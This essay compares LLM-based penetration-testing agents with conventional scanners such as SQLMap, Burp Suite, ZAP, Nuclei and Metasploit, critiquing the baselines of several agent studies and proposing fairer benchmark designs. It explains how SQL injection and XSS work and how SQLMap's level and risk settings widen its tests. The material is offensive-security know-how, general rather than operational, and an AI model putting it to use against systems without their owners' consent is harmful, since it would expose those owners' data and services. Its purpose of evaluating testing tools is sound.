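# Comparing LLM agents with SQLMap, Burp Suite and other automated security tools on the same vulnerabilities

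## What the tools and the agents do

A web application is a program that runs on a server and that people use through a browser, such as an online shop or a hospital's patient portal. For more than two decades, owners of web applications have had programs to help them find security flaws before attackers do. Widely used ones include SQLMap, Burp Suite, ZAP, Nuclei and Metasploit, which mostly follow rules, lists and scripts that people wrote beforehand. More recently, researchers and companies have built testing programs around large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many of them claim that these programs find flaws the older tools miss. Checking that claim requires comparing the two kinds of program on the same flaws, which easily goes wrong because they often do different jobs.

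### Vulnerabilities, exploits and CVEs

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody can use to do harm. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue such flaws, describes the harm in its *Terminology* as affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets leak, data changes without permission, or the service stops working. An exploit is the means of using the flaw. Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, defines an exploit in its *Glossary* as a program that takes advantage of one particular vulnerability and gives an attacker access to the system. Web testers use the word more loosely, for any request or series of requests that uses the flaw to do harm.

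The CVE Program gives each flaw in its catalogue an identifier, called a CVE ID, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. People also call the flaw itself "a CVE". A flaw in a popular content-management system will normally get an ID, but one in a single company's own booking site normally won't. This matters for the comparison because somebody can write a ready-made test for a public flaw in a popular product, but nobody has written one for the booking site.

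SQL injection happens when an application builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. For example, a shop's search page might insert the word a visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language most such databases use. If the programmer has not kept the command and the text separate, the database can run part of the text as SQL, and a visitor can write text that makes the command return other customers' records. Sometimes the stolen data appears on the page. Often it doesn't, and the tester has to infer success from side effects such as a database error, a page that changes slightly depending on whether an inserted condition is true, or a delayed reply.

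Cross-site scripting (XSS) has the same cause, but the injected text runs in a browser instead of a database. In stored XSS, the application saves one person's text, such as a product review, and puts it into a page without marking it as plain text. The next visitor's browser treats part of the review as a script and runs it with that visitor's permissions. In reflected XSS, the hostile text is in a link and the server sends it back in its reply. In DOM-based XSS, the page's own JavaScript inserts the text unsafely. All three take effect in the browser, so a tester who looks only at the server's reply can see that the text came back, but not whether a browser would run it.

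### Five conventional tools

In this comparison, a conventional tool is a scanner or exploit program that follows fixed rules, payload lists or modules, with no language model choosing its steps. A payload is the text a web testing tool puts into a request to provoke a flaw or, in Metasploit, the code that runs after a successful break-in. All five tools can do black-box testing, with access to the running application but not its source code.

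SQLMap deals only with SQL injection. According to its help text on Kali Linux, it needs a target to start, and sqlmap's *Features* lists the usual forms: a web address, a request from a saved file, or a proxy log. SQLMap then tests the parameters in the address and in submitted forms, the cookies, and two of the headers that browsers send, or only the parameters the tester picks. It has five techniques. Three rely on the side effects above (errors, differing pages, delays), one makes the database add its answer to the page, and one appends another complete command. Once a technique works, SQLMap may simply report that the parameter is injectable, or it can go on to identify the database product, list its tables and copy out their contents. On some databases it can also run commands on the server itself.

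Burp Suite, made by PortSwigger, is built around a proxy that sits between the browser and the application. According to PortSwigger's *Burp Proxy*, a tester can use it to intercept, inspect and modify traffic in both directions. The Professional edition adds an automatic scanner, which needs one or more start addresses and, to reach pages behind a login, credentials. A scan has two main phases, according to PortSwigger's *Burp Scanner*: a crawl, in which the scanner follows links, submits forms and maps the application, and an audit, in which it sends test requests and examines the replies. It returns a list of issues graded by severity and confidence. "We ran Burp" can therefore mean that a skilled tester worked by hand through the proxy for a week or that someone entered an address and left the scanner to run, and these are very different baselines for an agent.

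Whether Burp counts as a conventional tool now also depends on its settings. PortSwigger's *Running a full crawl and audit* describes an optional AI filter that removes false alarms about access control. In July 2026 the company opened a public beta of Burp AT. *Introducing Burp AT* (Hutchings, 2026) presents it as a way for testers to hand investigations to AI agents that use Burp's own tools. A study of Burp Suite Professional from that date on has to state whether these features were off.

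ZAP, the Zed Attack Proxy, is free and open source. It too can act as a proxy, but in its simplest use it runs unattended. According to ZAP's *Getting Started*, the tester enters an address, a "spider" crawls the site, a passive scan inspects every page without altering anything, and an active scan then launches known attacks at every page and parameter the spider found. ZAP lists the resulting alerts in order of risk. The traditional spider reads links from the page source and is fast, but it often misses parts of applications that rely heavily on JavaScript. For those applications, ZAP's developers recommend a slower spider that drives real browsers. Without login settings, neither the spiders nor the scans can get past a login page.

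Nuclei has a narrower method. ProjectDiscovery's *Introduction to Nuclei Templates* describes each check as a template, a short text file that defines which requests to send and how to process the replies, for example by looking for a certain word or pattern. Nuclei takes a list of addresses and a set of templates, and reports which templates matched. The review site AppSec Santa counts more than 12,000 templates in the official collection and notes that Nuclei does not crawl an application to find forms to inject. Nuclei is quick and precise when someone has already described the flaw in a template. It will usually miss the booking site's private flaw, unless a template for some general mistake happens to match it.

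Metasploit is a library of modules. The tester picks an exploit module for a specific flaw and points it at a target. If the exploit succeeds, the tester gets access, often through a command line on the attacked machine. Auxiliary modules do other work such as scanning. Many exploit modules can also run a check first, without a full attack, and Metasploit's *Class* reference for these checks defines a scale of results. "Detected" means that the service is running but the check could not determine whether it is vulnerable. "Appears" rests on indirect signs such as a version number. Only "Vulnerable" requires hard evidence, such as the output of a command the check ran on the target. "Safe" does not prove that the target is secure, because the developers recommend it when the check fails to trigger the flaw or even to find the service.

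### How an agent works through a page

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or its budget runs out. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into web requests or commands, returns the results, stores notes and enforces the limits.

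On the shop's search page, the model starts with its instructions and the address, and requests the page, which the harness fetches. The model finds a search box and sees that the word a visitor types reappears in the address. It guesses that the word ends up in a database command, and sends a search term that would break a badly built command. The server returns an error, whereas an ordinary word returns a list of products. The error fits the guess, but a crash elsewhere in the shop could also cause it, so the model next sends a pair of requests whose pages should differ only if the database is interpreting the text. If both return the message "invalid characters", the model guesses that there is a filter in front of the database and chooses a new test. It repeats this cycle of reading, guessing and testing without following a sequence written in advance.

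Agents differ widely in how much of the testing sequence the model controls. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, gave three general programming assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, the address of a deliberately vulnerable web application and let them write scripts, run them, read the output and revise. The harness did little beyond isolating the agent, logging its work and capping the cost. In the system that Jaswal and Baghel (2026) describe in *AWE*, programmers fixed the phases, and the model fills in the part that depends on the particular page. For XSS, the system sends harmless markers to see where input reappears in a page, identifies the context (plain page text, say, or the inside of a script), and probes which characters the application filters. Only then does it ask the model for candidate inputs, which it tries in a real browser.

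A scanner follows a fixed sequence, at least in outline. Burp Scanner breaks every request into insertion points, the places where the application might process outside data, and sends its payloads to each one in turn. It orders this work with a PortSwigger formula that gives each item a priority based 80% on attack surface, meaning how many new insertion points the item adds, and 20% on "interest". Interest is 40% the type of action, 40% the type of content and 20% whether the page needs a login. The formula does not include what the site sells or what a field is for.

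ZAP's developers give the example of a spider that fills in a registration form with basic default data. If the form requires a valid email address, the spider may enter a random string, get an error, and leave whatever is behind the form unexplored. A human user would read the error and enter a proper address, and an agent can do the same.

Conventional tools also adapt to an application's responses. Burp Scanner detects when its session has expired, returns to its last checkpoint and resumes. It also detects layers of encoding and copies them. SQLMap identifies the database from its replies and adjusts to it. But a scanner can only take branches its programmers wrote before the scan, while an agent's model can take one that nobody foresaw. Jaswal and Baghel conclude that signature-driven scanners cannot invent new payloads when an application filters input in an unusual way. That is a reasonable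 argument from the scanners' design, but their experiment doesn't test it because its baseline is MAPTA, another LLM agent, rather than a scanner.

Fixed sequences also have advantages, since a scanner tries every insertion point on its list and does much the same on every run. Agents can be less thorough. Jaswal and Baghel write that general-purpose agents try a few generic inputs, fail to work out why the application blocked them, and stop. Agents also vary from run to run. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex twice on the same 104 applications, it solved 70 each time, but only 59 were solved in both runs.

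### Four jobs

"Finding a vulnerability" covers at least four jobs, all of which apply to the shop's search page. The first is to find the search box among perhaps hundreds of inputs and suspect it. The second is to recognise that its odd behaviour points to SQL injection and not to an ordinary bug. The third is to confirm the flaw by showing that the database interprets the visitor's text as SQL. The fourth is to exploit the flaw, for example by extracting a customer's record.

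Metasploit's scale distinguishes recognizing a possible vulnerability ("Appears") from confirming it ("Vulnerable"). Most reports of results make this distinction less carefully, and the tools differ in how much of each task they do.

| Tool | Finds a suspicious input | Recognises the flaw | Confirms it | Exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLMap | Only within the target it receives | SQL injection only | Yes | Yes, up to copying the database |
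| Burp Scanner | Yes, by crawling | Yes, many kinds | For some kinds | Mostly leaves this to the tester |
| ZAP | Yes, by crawling | Yes, many kinds | In part, through the active scan | Mostly leaves this to the tester |
| Nuclei | No, it probes given addresses | Where a template exists | Depends on the template | Rarely |
| Metasploit | Little, through auxiliary modules | Some modules, through a check | Some modules, through a check | Yes, where a module exists |
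| LLM agent | Attempts it | Attempts it | Attempts it, given the means to run code or a browser | Attempts it, if its instructions allow |

Much of the confusion in published claims comes from comparing the tools in this table as if they did the same job. Dhakal and colleagues used applications from the XBOW benchmark, where each application hides a secret string and an agent scores only by retrieving it. Burp Scanner could identify the vulnerable parameter there and still score nothing, because only exploitation counts. Counting reported issues instead favors scanners, because it credits them for suspected vulnerabilities they never confirmed. When a study gives SQLMap the vulnerable parameter, it doesn't test whether SQLMap can find it.

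### Standalone and tool-equipped agents

Agents and conventional tools also overlap, since an agent that can run commands can run SQLMap. A standalone agent works without human help and without calling the conventional tools the study compares it with, while a tool-equipped agent may call them.

NodeZero, a commercial testing product, is tool-equipped by design. *AI Has Ideas. sqlmap Has Receipts* (Goyette, 2026) describes how it works. NodeZero crawls the application, and a language model picks out inputs that could plausibly end up in a database command, such as an unusual header that seems to carry a customer number. SQLMap then tests those inputs and makes the final decision on whether they are vulnerable. Goyette works for the vendor, Horizon3.ai, which licenses SQLMap, so his praise of the arrangement is not independent evidence that it works better. NodeZero does show how one product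 can divide the four jobs among different programs.

Other tool-equipped agents are easier to miss. Dhakal and colleagues call their programming assistants "plain" agents because they added no security-specific machinery. But the agents ran on Kali Linux, a distribution for security testers that packages SQLMap and many other tools. Unless the installation left those tools out or something stopped the agents from using them, these agents were tool-equipped, and readers can tell only from the command logs whether a given success came from the model's own requests or from SQLMap.

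Standalone agents and agents that can call existing security tools are both worth testing, but their results support different conclusions. If a standalone agent beats SQLMap on SQL injection, that is evidence that a model can replace the tool. If the agent could call SQLMap, the result shows at most that a model can operate SQLMap well, perhaps better than running it with default settings, and the natural comparison is then with a competent person using the same tool.

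The question is which side finds or exploits more of the same vulnerabilities, and how much money and time each uses, when both have comparable information and budgets. Most of the difficulty is in making the information and budgets comparable. SQLMap typically starts from a particular request, while an agent may start from the home page or a description of the flaw. Budgets are also measured differently. Dhakal and colleagues stopped each GPT-5 run at 75 cents' worth of model use, and Jaswal and Baghel allowed ten minutes for each page or function under test. A free scanner uses mostly machine time, plus the hours somebody spends afterwards sorting its real findings from the false ones.

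## The 2024 studies that started the dispute

The dispute over agents and scanners goes back largely to three studies released in 2024 by one group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Most of their agents ran on versions of GPT-4 from around that time, so the scores don't show what agents can do now. The group's choice of baselines still matters, because the 0% it reported for conventional tools only partly measures what those tools can do.

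### Fifteen sandboxed websites

The first study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024), tested an agent on 15 websites that the researchers had built and isolated from the internet. Each site had a goal, such as stealing a user's private data. The agent had a browser that it controlled through software, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking. It was not told which flaw to look for, and it had five ten-minute attempts at each site.

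Using GPT-4, the agent reached the goal in at least one of five attempts on 11 of the 15 sites. The share of sites solved this way, 73.3%, is called pass@5. Of the 75 individual attempts, 32 (42.7%) succeeded. The agent succeeded in all five attempts on a plain SQL injection and on cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attack that tricks a logged-in user into submitting a request the attacker wrote. It succeeded once in five attempts on a harder SQL injection, where the server returned no error messages.

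The baselines were all other language models. GPT-3.5 solved one site and eight open-source models solved none. OpenChat 3.5, one of the open-source models, targeted the right kind of flaw in 25.3% of its attempts but failed to exploit it. If Fang and colleagues had counted suspected flaws, which scanner reports include, that model would have scored well above zero.

They also compared the agent's cost with a person's. A run cost $4.19 on average, or $9.81 per success once the failed runs are included, against about $80 for a security analyst. The $80 figure relies on their estimate, made after doing several of the hacks themselves, that checking a site for one flaw takes 20 minutes. Adams (2024), writing on the website of the university's computer science department, presented this as showing that agents hack websites more quickly and cheaply than human developers. Nobody had timed any developers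 against the agent or priced a run of SQLMap.

### Rohlf's objection

Chris Rohlf, who had tested web applications professionally many years before, criticised the lack of a comparison with existing tools. On 19 February, Rohlf (2024) argued in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* that SQLMap and Burp already discover and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force. This works because a web server that receives a bad request returns an error and keeps running, so a tool can fail dozens or hundreds of times. Fang and colleagues presented SQL injection without error messages as one of the agent's most complex feats, but Rohlf said testers had automated it more than 15 years earlier. He concluded that without a baseline, nobody could judge whether the agent gave an attacker any advantage.

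Rohlf is right about that, and the study has no data that could settle the question. But he didn't run the tools either. His claim that existing tools do as well or better at much lower cost rests on experience, and the task list suggests that their results would have been more mixed. Four of the 15 tasks were SQL injections, the only kind of flaw SQLMap handles, and GPT-4 solved three of them. The other 11 included guessing passwords, which he notes takes a good word list and no intelligence, but also uploading a disguised script and using XSS to steal a secret from an administrator's page. Burp Scanner might have flagged some of those flaws, but the study gave credit only for reaching each task's goal.

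Rohlf also noticed that in one example the agent read source code that showed how the site built its database command. He took this to mean that the agent could see the sites' code. If so, the test was not black-box, and a fair baseline would have needed the same access. It is unclear from the study whether he was right, because Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt and the website details on ethical grounds.

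Rohlf's comparison of request counts is weaker. The agent needed between 5 and 48 function calls per successful hack, which he judged similar to, or a little below, what he'd expect from traditional tools. He assumed that each function call is one web request, but an agent with a Python interpreter can send many requests in one call, so the two counts may not be comparable.

In their only test outside the laboratory, Fang and colleagues ran the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one XSS flaw. Here too they ran no scanner, so it is unclear whether the agent missed flaws or the sites had few to find.

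### Fifteen public flaws

Two months later the group did run conventional tools. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws in real open-source software for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but not yet patched on the system under attack. Most of the 15 were in web applications, including WordPress plugins, a ticket reservation system and an accounting program.

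The agent was 91 lines of code and had a browser, a command line, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. It also received the CVE description, a short public explanation of the flaw. With GPT-4 it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts, a pass@5 of 86.7%, and succeeded in 40.0% of single attempts. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models, ZAP and Metasploit all scored 0%. The abstract reports the 87% and the 0% in the same sentence.

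The gap between 13 and 0 is clearly large, but the two sides' tasks differed in several respects.

The biggest difference between the agent's test and ZAP's is that the agent received a description of each vulnerability. When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, the agent's pass@5 fell from 87% to 7%, or one vulnerability out of 15. ZAP starts from an address and doesn't use a description, so its scan is much more comparable to the agent's run without one. In that comparison, the agent exploited one vulnerability and ZAP exploited none.

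Without the description, the agent identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them. Fang and colleagues write that ZAP and Metasploit neither found nor exploited any. This difference in detection is evidence for the agent, and more useful than the headline result. It would be stronger if the paper reported whether ZAP had login details, which of its spiders it used and how long it ran.

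Fang and colleagues state that they could not run ZAP or Metasploit on several of the flaws, for example because the flaws were in Python packages. They don't say which flaws or how many, yet they report 0% for the tools on the benchmark and later write that the scanners cannot find any of the vulnerabilities. At least two of the 15 were not in websites. One was in runc, a program that runs other programs in isolated containers, and the other was in a Python package for astronomy. The agent exploited both. Without these two, the agent would score 11 of 13 and the tools 0 of at most 13. The tools' rate is still zero, but it is based on fewer trials than the benchmark figure implies.

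Fang and colleagues did not test SQLMap or Burp, and they mention Burp only in their survey of related work. One of the 15 flaws was an SQL injection in a WordPress plugin, the type of flaw SQLMap is designed for. It had been public since September 2021, more than two years before the end of GPT-4's training data, so the model may well have read about it. Running SQLMap could have added at most one success for the conventional tools, still far fewer than GPT-4's 13. But the study does not show how agents compare with SQLMap, and it cannot support the broader claim that conventional tools as a class score zero.

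Finally, the group judged success by hand and did not publish its criteria. The people who built the agent also decided whether each of its runs counted as an exploit, and whether a ZAP alert on the right page with a vague label counted as finding the flaw. They did not release the agent's code, and they withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request, so others could not repeat the runs.

### What the agent could look up

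GPT-4 might have succeeded because it had already read about the flaws. Fang and colleagues have a good answer to this: 11 of the 15 became public after the model's training data ended, and the agent exploited 9 of those 11. (Their related figure for finding flaws without the description is less tidy. They give 55.6% of the flaws from after that date, which fits 5 out of 9 but no whole number out of 11.)

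That answer does not cover web search. In April, Rohlf (2024) reported in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, which may not be the same as the 11 recent flaws. The exploits were all simple and linked from the flaws' entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. An agent with a description and a search engine could have found and copied the exploit. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a CVE description, it failed, which he attributed to a detail that was in the public exploits but not in the description.

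This was one informal attempt by a critic, and it doesn't show that the agent copied anything. The agent's logs would settle the question, but Fang and colleagues didn't publish them. They also don't mention blocking searches for the flaws, which they reported doing in their next study. If the agent did copy public exploits, its success is still worth something, since people get paid to adapt existing exploits to particular installations. But then the natural baseline is a tester with the same exploit, or Nuclei with a template for the flaw, and the study included neither.

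Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since evaluated how much language models can speed up writing exploits for flaws that already have a patch. The doubts about GPT-4's 13 successes therefore concern one 2024 experiment, not whether models can write exploits at all.

### Can scanners exploit anything?

Fang and colleagues also defend their comparison by arguing that scanners "cannot autonomously exploit vulnerabilities" and are therefore strictly weaker than the agent.

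This is largely right for ZAP. It is hard to accept for Metasploit, whose exploit modules are built to break into systems, and it would be wrong for SQLMap, which the study left out. In their own survey of related work, Fang and colleagues list ZAP, Metasploit and Burp under research on automatic detection and exploitation.

Autonomy may partly distinguish the agent from Metasploit, since the agent decides its own next step while a person has to choose a Metasploit module and aim it. But the agent got much of that choice from the vulnerability description. An agent that reads "SQL injection in this plugin" and then carries it out is doing the job of a tester who looks up a module by its CVE ID and runs it. Without the description, the agent had to choose for itself and managed one exploit.

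The argument also undercuts the score, because if scanners cannot exploit anything, they will get 0% on any exploitation benchmark by definition. Metasploit's zero has a similar explanation. It can exploit a flaw only if somebody has written a module for it, and most of these flaws had been public for less than three months. Fang and colleagues don't report whether modules existed, or which ones they tried. If there were none, the zero reflects how quickly volunteers add modules for obscure software. That is a limitation of Metasploit and a reason for an attacker to want an agent, but it doesn't show how the two would compare on a flaw that Metasploit covers.

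### A team of agents

The drop from 87% to 7% gave the group an obvious weakness to work on. Fang and colleagues had noticed that without the description, the agent usually settled on one type of flaw and never went back to try another. In June, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) described a system called HPTSA that divides the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the website, a manager decides which specialist to send, and each specialist attempts one kind of attack, such as XSS or SQL injection. A revised version by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) appeared under the same title at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

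| | June 2024 version | EACL 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the benchmark | 15 stated, 14 listed | 14 |
| HPTSA with GPT-4, pass@5 | 53% | 42% |
| HPTSA with GPT-4, single attempts | 33.3% | 18% |
| ZAP run alone | 0% | 0% |
| Metasploit run alone | 0% | 0% |
| SQLMap run alone | Not run | Not run |
| ZAP inside the agent team | Yes | Yes |
| SQLMap inside the agent team | No | Yes |

The difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of adding SQLMap, because the group also replaced two of the listed flaws. The lower figures are better to cite because they come from the later, peer-reviewed version. That version also tests o3, a newer OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did slightly worse than GPT-4, scoring 36% at pass@5 and succeeding in 16% of single attempts. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the reference documents without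 adapting them to the site. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that HPTSA needs a model that adapts to what it finds.

"Zero-day" is a misleading label for these flaws, because all 14 had CVE entries. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper about another testing agent, puts HPTSA's "zero-day" in quotation marks and comments that the term usually refers to flaws the public doesn't know about. The group chose flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, withheld the descriptions and made sure by hand that the agents didn't search for them. This sensible design fixes the two largest problems of the April study, because the agents no longer had descriptions that ZAP couldn't use and couldn't fetch a finished exploit. All the targets were web applications this time, so ZAP could at least attempt them.

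ZAP's 0% is therefore more informative here than in April, but its meaning still depends on whether ZAP received the same user accounts as the agents, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. They customised the agents' prompts for each target to include what an attack required, such as a user account. In their worked example, a content-management system called flusity-CMS, the agents logged in with the account and found both known flaws in the administration pages. Without the account, ZAP could not have reached those pages, however good its tests were.

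In the same example, an agent in one run exploited a real XSS flaw in the page for creating posts, but it wasn't the flaw in the CVE entry. Zhu and colleagues counted only the listed flaws, again by reading the logs, so a ZAP alert on the same page would presumably not have counted either. They don't report whether ZAP raised any such alerts.

Metasploit's score of zero is even less informative than before. Its modules cover only known flaws, so it cannot succeed in a test that treats every flaw as unknown.

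Zhu and colleagues never ran SQLMap by itself on the three targets, out of 14, that are listed as SQL injections. In the June version, they explained that they had not given it to the agents either, because its delay-based tests took longer than the ten minutes OpenAI's system allowed. By 2026 the SQL injection specialist had SQLMap and another specialist had ZAP, so the table compares ZAP alone with HPTSA, a team that could also use ZAP. They tested the team without its documents, its specialists and its hierarchy, but never without its scanners, so it is not known how many of its successes came from using SQLMap.

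HPTSA failed to exploit one of the three SQL injections. The flaw was on an administrator's page with no visible input fields and an address that was hard to discover, and the agents never found the page. SQLMap probably would not have found it from the site's home address either, but it might have confirmed the flaw within minutes if given the page's address. Running HPTSA from that address would have shown whether the agents lacked the skill to exploit the flaw or only the address.

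## Choosing the task, the information given and the baseline settings

Study designers can avoid ambiguous failures, like HPTSA's on the hidden administrator's page, by deciding beforehand what task the agents and conventional tools will perform, where each will start, and what settings the conventional tools will use. These choices can matter more than the choice of tool. For example, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given the vulnerability descriptions.

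### The job and the unit

Confirming a flaw is usually the fairest of the four jobs to compare, because most of the tools can do it for at least some flaws and a third party can check the proof. Scoring exploitation almost entirely excludes Burp Scanner and ZAP, and scoring suspicions favors whichever agent or tool reports the most. Comparing exploitation still makes sense for a company that wants to know what an attacker could do to its site. In that case, the study should compare the agents with SQLMap and Metasploit and state which of its flaws those tools could have exploited.

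The designers also have to choose how much each test covers. A test can cover a single parameter (such as the shop's search term), a single request with all its parameters, cookies and headers, or a whole application, starting from the home page.

A good result on a single parameter doesn't show how well a tool would do on a whole site. In *Practical Identification of SQL Injection Vulnerabilities*, a guide for the US government's computer emergency team, Dougherty (2012) worked through three examples with SQLMap, which confirmed a flaw in each after only 30, 39 and 106 requests. But Dougherty had already found the parameters to test. In the first example, he browsed a WordPress site through ZAP, let ZAP's spider look for more pages, picked out one plugin's address and passed it to SQLMap. The three successes therefore don't show what SQLMap would find in a site of several hundred pages.

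The application score alone can't distinguish weak crawling from weak testing. If a crawler reaches half of the vulnerable parameters in a set of applications and the tool behind it confirms 90% of those, the pair finds 45% of the flaws. A pair that reaches 90% and confirms half of those also finds 45%, although the first pair needs a better crawler and the second needs better tests.

False alarms become more likely as a tool tests more parameters. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of safe parameters will raise one false alarm on average in an application with 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the tool would flag most applications of that size that have no flaw.

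Scoring by application also hides how many flaws each side found, since an agent that stops after the first of five flaws may still have "solved" the application. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of them at the security company Ethiack, propose counting validated findings instead. These are reported flaws that match an entry in the ground truth, the list of flaws known to exist in the target. The list's writers can limit the test to severe flaws or to one category, but the same limit must then apply to the reports. Otherwise, in a test limited to SQL injection, every correct XSS report from Burp Scanner would count as a false alarm.

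### Matching what each side knows

The agent and the conventional tool should get the same facts, in a form each can use. If the tool can't use a fact, the study should either withhold it from the agent or compare the agent with a different tool.

The starting address is the easiest information to give every tool equally. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave their agents only the web address of each of 30 vulnerable applications from the XBOW benchmark. Burp Scanner and ZAP could start from the same address. SQLMap could too, but the tester would have to turn on its options for following links and reading forms, because by default it tests only the address it receives.

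The agents' prompt described them as experts in capture-the-flag contests, where players hunt for a hidden string, and told them to identify the vulnerability and capture the flag. This implied that there was a flaw to find, which gave the agents a reason to keep looking after a dozen failures, whereas a scanner runs the same checks whether or not a flaw exists. Designers can remove most of this advantage by including repaired copies of the targets and telling the agents that some targets may not be vulnerable.

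A machine's name can also help an LLM agent a lot, but a scanner can't use it. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing agent, on deliberately vulnerable machines. Their fixed prompt gave the machine's name, operating system, network address and objective, but no plan of attack. The machines have public walkthroughs, which Lovelace and colleagues say may well be in the models' training data. A model that has read the walkthrough for a machine called Bob may need only that name to know how to attack it.

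Login details need more care, because a tool can lose its login without anyone noticing. In Dougherty's third example, the flaw was on a page behind a login, and SQLMap would have missed it without a logged-in user's cookie. The same cookie carried the practice application's difficulty setting, and SQLMap would also have missed the flaw with that setting on high. The LLM agent and the tools it is compared with therefore need the same account and target settings, and somebody should check the server's logs to confirm that each stayed logged in. SQLMap can pick up a fresh session when the old one expires, according to sqlmap. Burp Scanner maintains its session automatically only when it has crawled the site itself, so a tester who gives it a single saved request has to maintain the login some other way.

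Many applications also have an API, a set of addresses meant for other programs, and their developers often publish a machine-readable description of it. An agent can read this file, so scanners that accept such files should get it too. For SQLMap, the testers can turn each entry into a saved request, which it accepts as input.

Source code is harder to match, because all five conventional tools test the running application and would ignore the code. An agent that has the code should therefore be compared with a program that analyses code. This is why it matters whether the first Illinois agent could read its targets' code, as Rohlf suspected. Conde and colleagues point out that their scoring works the same way with or without source code because it uses only the reported findings, but it doesn't correct for differences in the information given to the agent and the tools.

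Testers can sometimes translate a vulnerability description into input for a tool. If the CVE entry names the page and the parameter, SQLMap should get a request to that page with that parameter marked for testing. If it names only the product and version, the nearest match is a Nuclei template or a Metasploit module for that flaw. If neither exists, the study can credit the agent with doing something the tools could not do, but should leave that result out of the average for the matched cases.

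### Separating the search from the exploit

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's ability to exploit a flaw a failed search hides. They built 70 test applications from two public collections of vulnerable software and ran open-source testing agents against them in two stages. In the reconnaissance stage, the agent explored the application and had to name the CVE ID of its flaw. If it failed, the test software paused the run and put the correct ID into the prompt, a step that Yu and colleagues call ground-truth injection. Every agent therefore started the exploitation stage knowing which flaw to exploit. Yu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent caused the expected harm, such as gaining remote control of the server.

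Their abstract gives a success rate of up to 90.0% with accurate information about the vulnerability, against roughly 50% recall, the share of flaws the agents identified, when they searched alone. The two figures come from different conditions. To get 90%, the agent also needed a knowledge base of templates showing how to demonstrate known flaws. Yu and colleagues ran five agents with and without it on 50 of the vulnerabilities, all with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model:

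| Agent | Identified, no templates | Exploited, no templates | Identified, with templates | Exploited, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Most of the abstract's gap between searching and exploiting, from 50% to 90%, comes from the templates. Without templates, the five agents together identified 134 of a possible 250 flaws and exploited 142. With templates, they identified 217 and exploited 188, so searching was the easier stage. The templates are much like the ready-made tests in Nuclei, so an agent that has them should be compared with a scanner that has them too.

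Testing identification and exploitation separately was still worthwhile. Without templates, Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it after getting the ID. An end-to-end test would have recorded all 51 as failures to exploit. If those cases all fall within the 250 runs, the agents also identified 43 flaws that they then couldn't exploit. The totals for identification and exploitation are similar because these two groups are nearly the same size.

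Yu and colleagues attribute the missed identifications mainly to agents failing to pick out the relevant details from long scan logs. If so, the logs may already have contained the details needed, and a short script that searched them for known product versions might have done better than the model. The study didn't test a scanner on its own, so we can't tell whether it would have.

Scanners need the same separation, since ZAP can miss a flaw because its spider never reached the page or because its tests failed there. The tester can run the scanner from the home page first, and then give it the exact request that contains each flaw. If it finds the flaw only in the second run, the problem was in its crawling. Burp Scanner can audit chosen requests without a crawl, and SQLMap accepts a saved request.

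The CVE ID is a poor piece of information to supply in such a test, since Burp Scanner and SQLMap can't use it and a model may remember its published exploit. Requiring an agent to name the ID is also a strict test of recognition, because an agent that wrote "SQL injection in the search parameter" without the right number would fail. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests of unknown flaws instead supply the address, the parameter and the general type of weakness, which would also suit the conventional tools.

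It would probably also be cleaner to run every system from both starting points on a fresh copy of the target than to give a system the answer only after it fails. Yu and colleagues do the latter, so some of their agents start exploiting after a successful search and others after a confused one.

### Setting up the conventional tools

SQLMap's default run is deliberately light. The help text in Kali Linux's *sqlmap*, for version 1.10.6, gives the default level of tests as 1 out of 5 and the default risk as 1 out of 3. According to SQLMap's user manual, level 1 tests only the parameters in the address and in submitted forms. Level 2 adds cookies, level 3 adds the User-Agent and Referer headers, and by level 5 SQLMap tries far more payloads and ways of fitting them into the surrounding command. A default run will therefore miss every injection through a cookie, however simple the flaw. The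 manual strongly recommends raising the level before reporting that SQLMap can't detect an injection, and researchers should do the same before publishing a low score for it.

The risk setting controls how much damage the tests might do. Value 2 adds tests that run slow, heavy queries, and value 3 adds tests built on the SQL word OR. If the flaw is in a command that updates records, an OR test can change every row in the table. That makes value 3 too dangerous for a live shop, but it is fine on a disposable copy if the testers restore the database afterwards.

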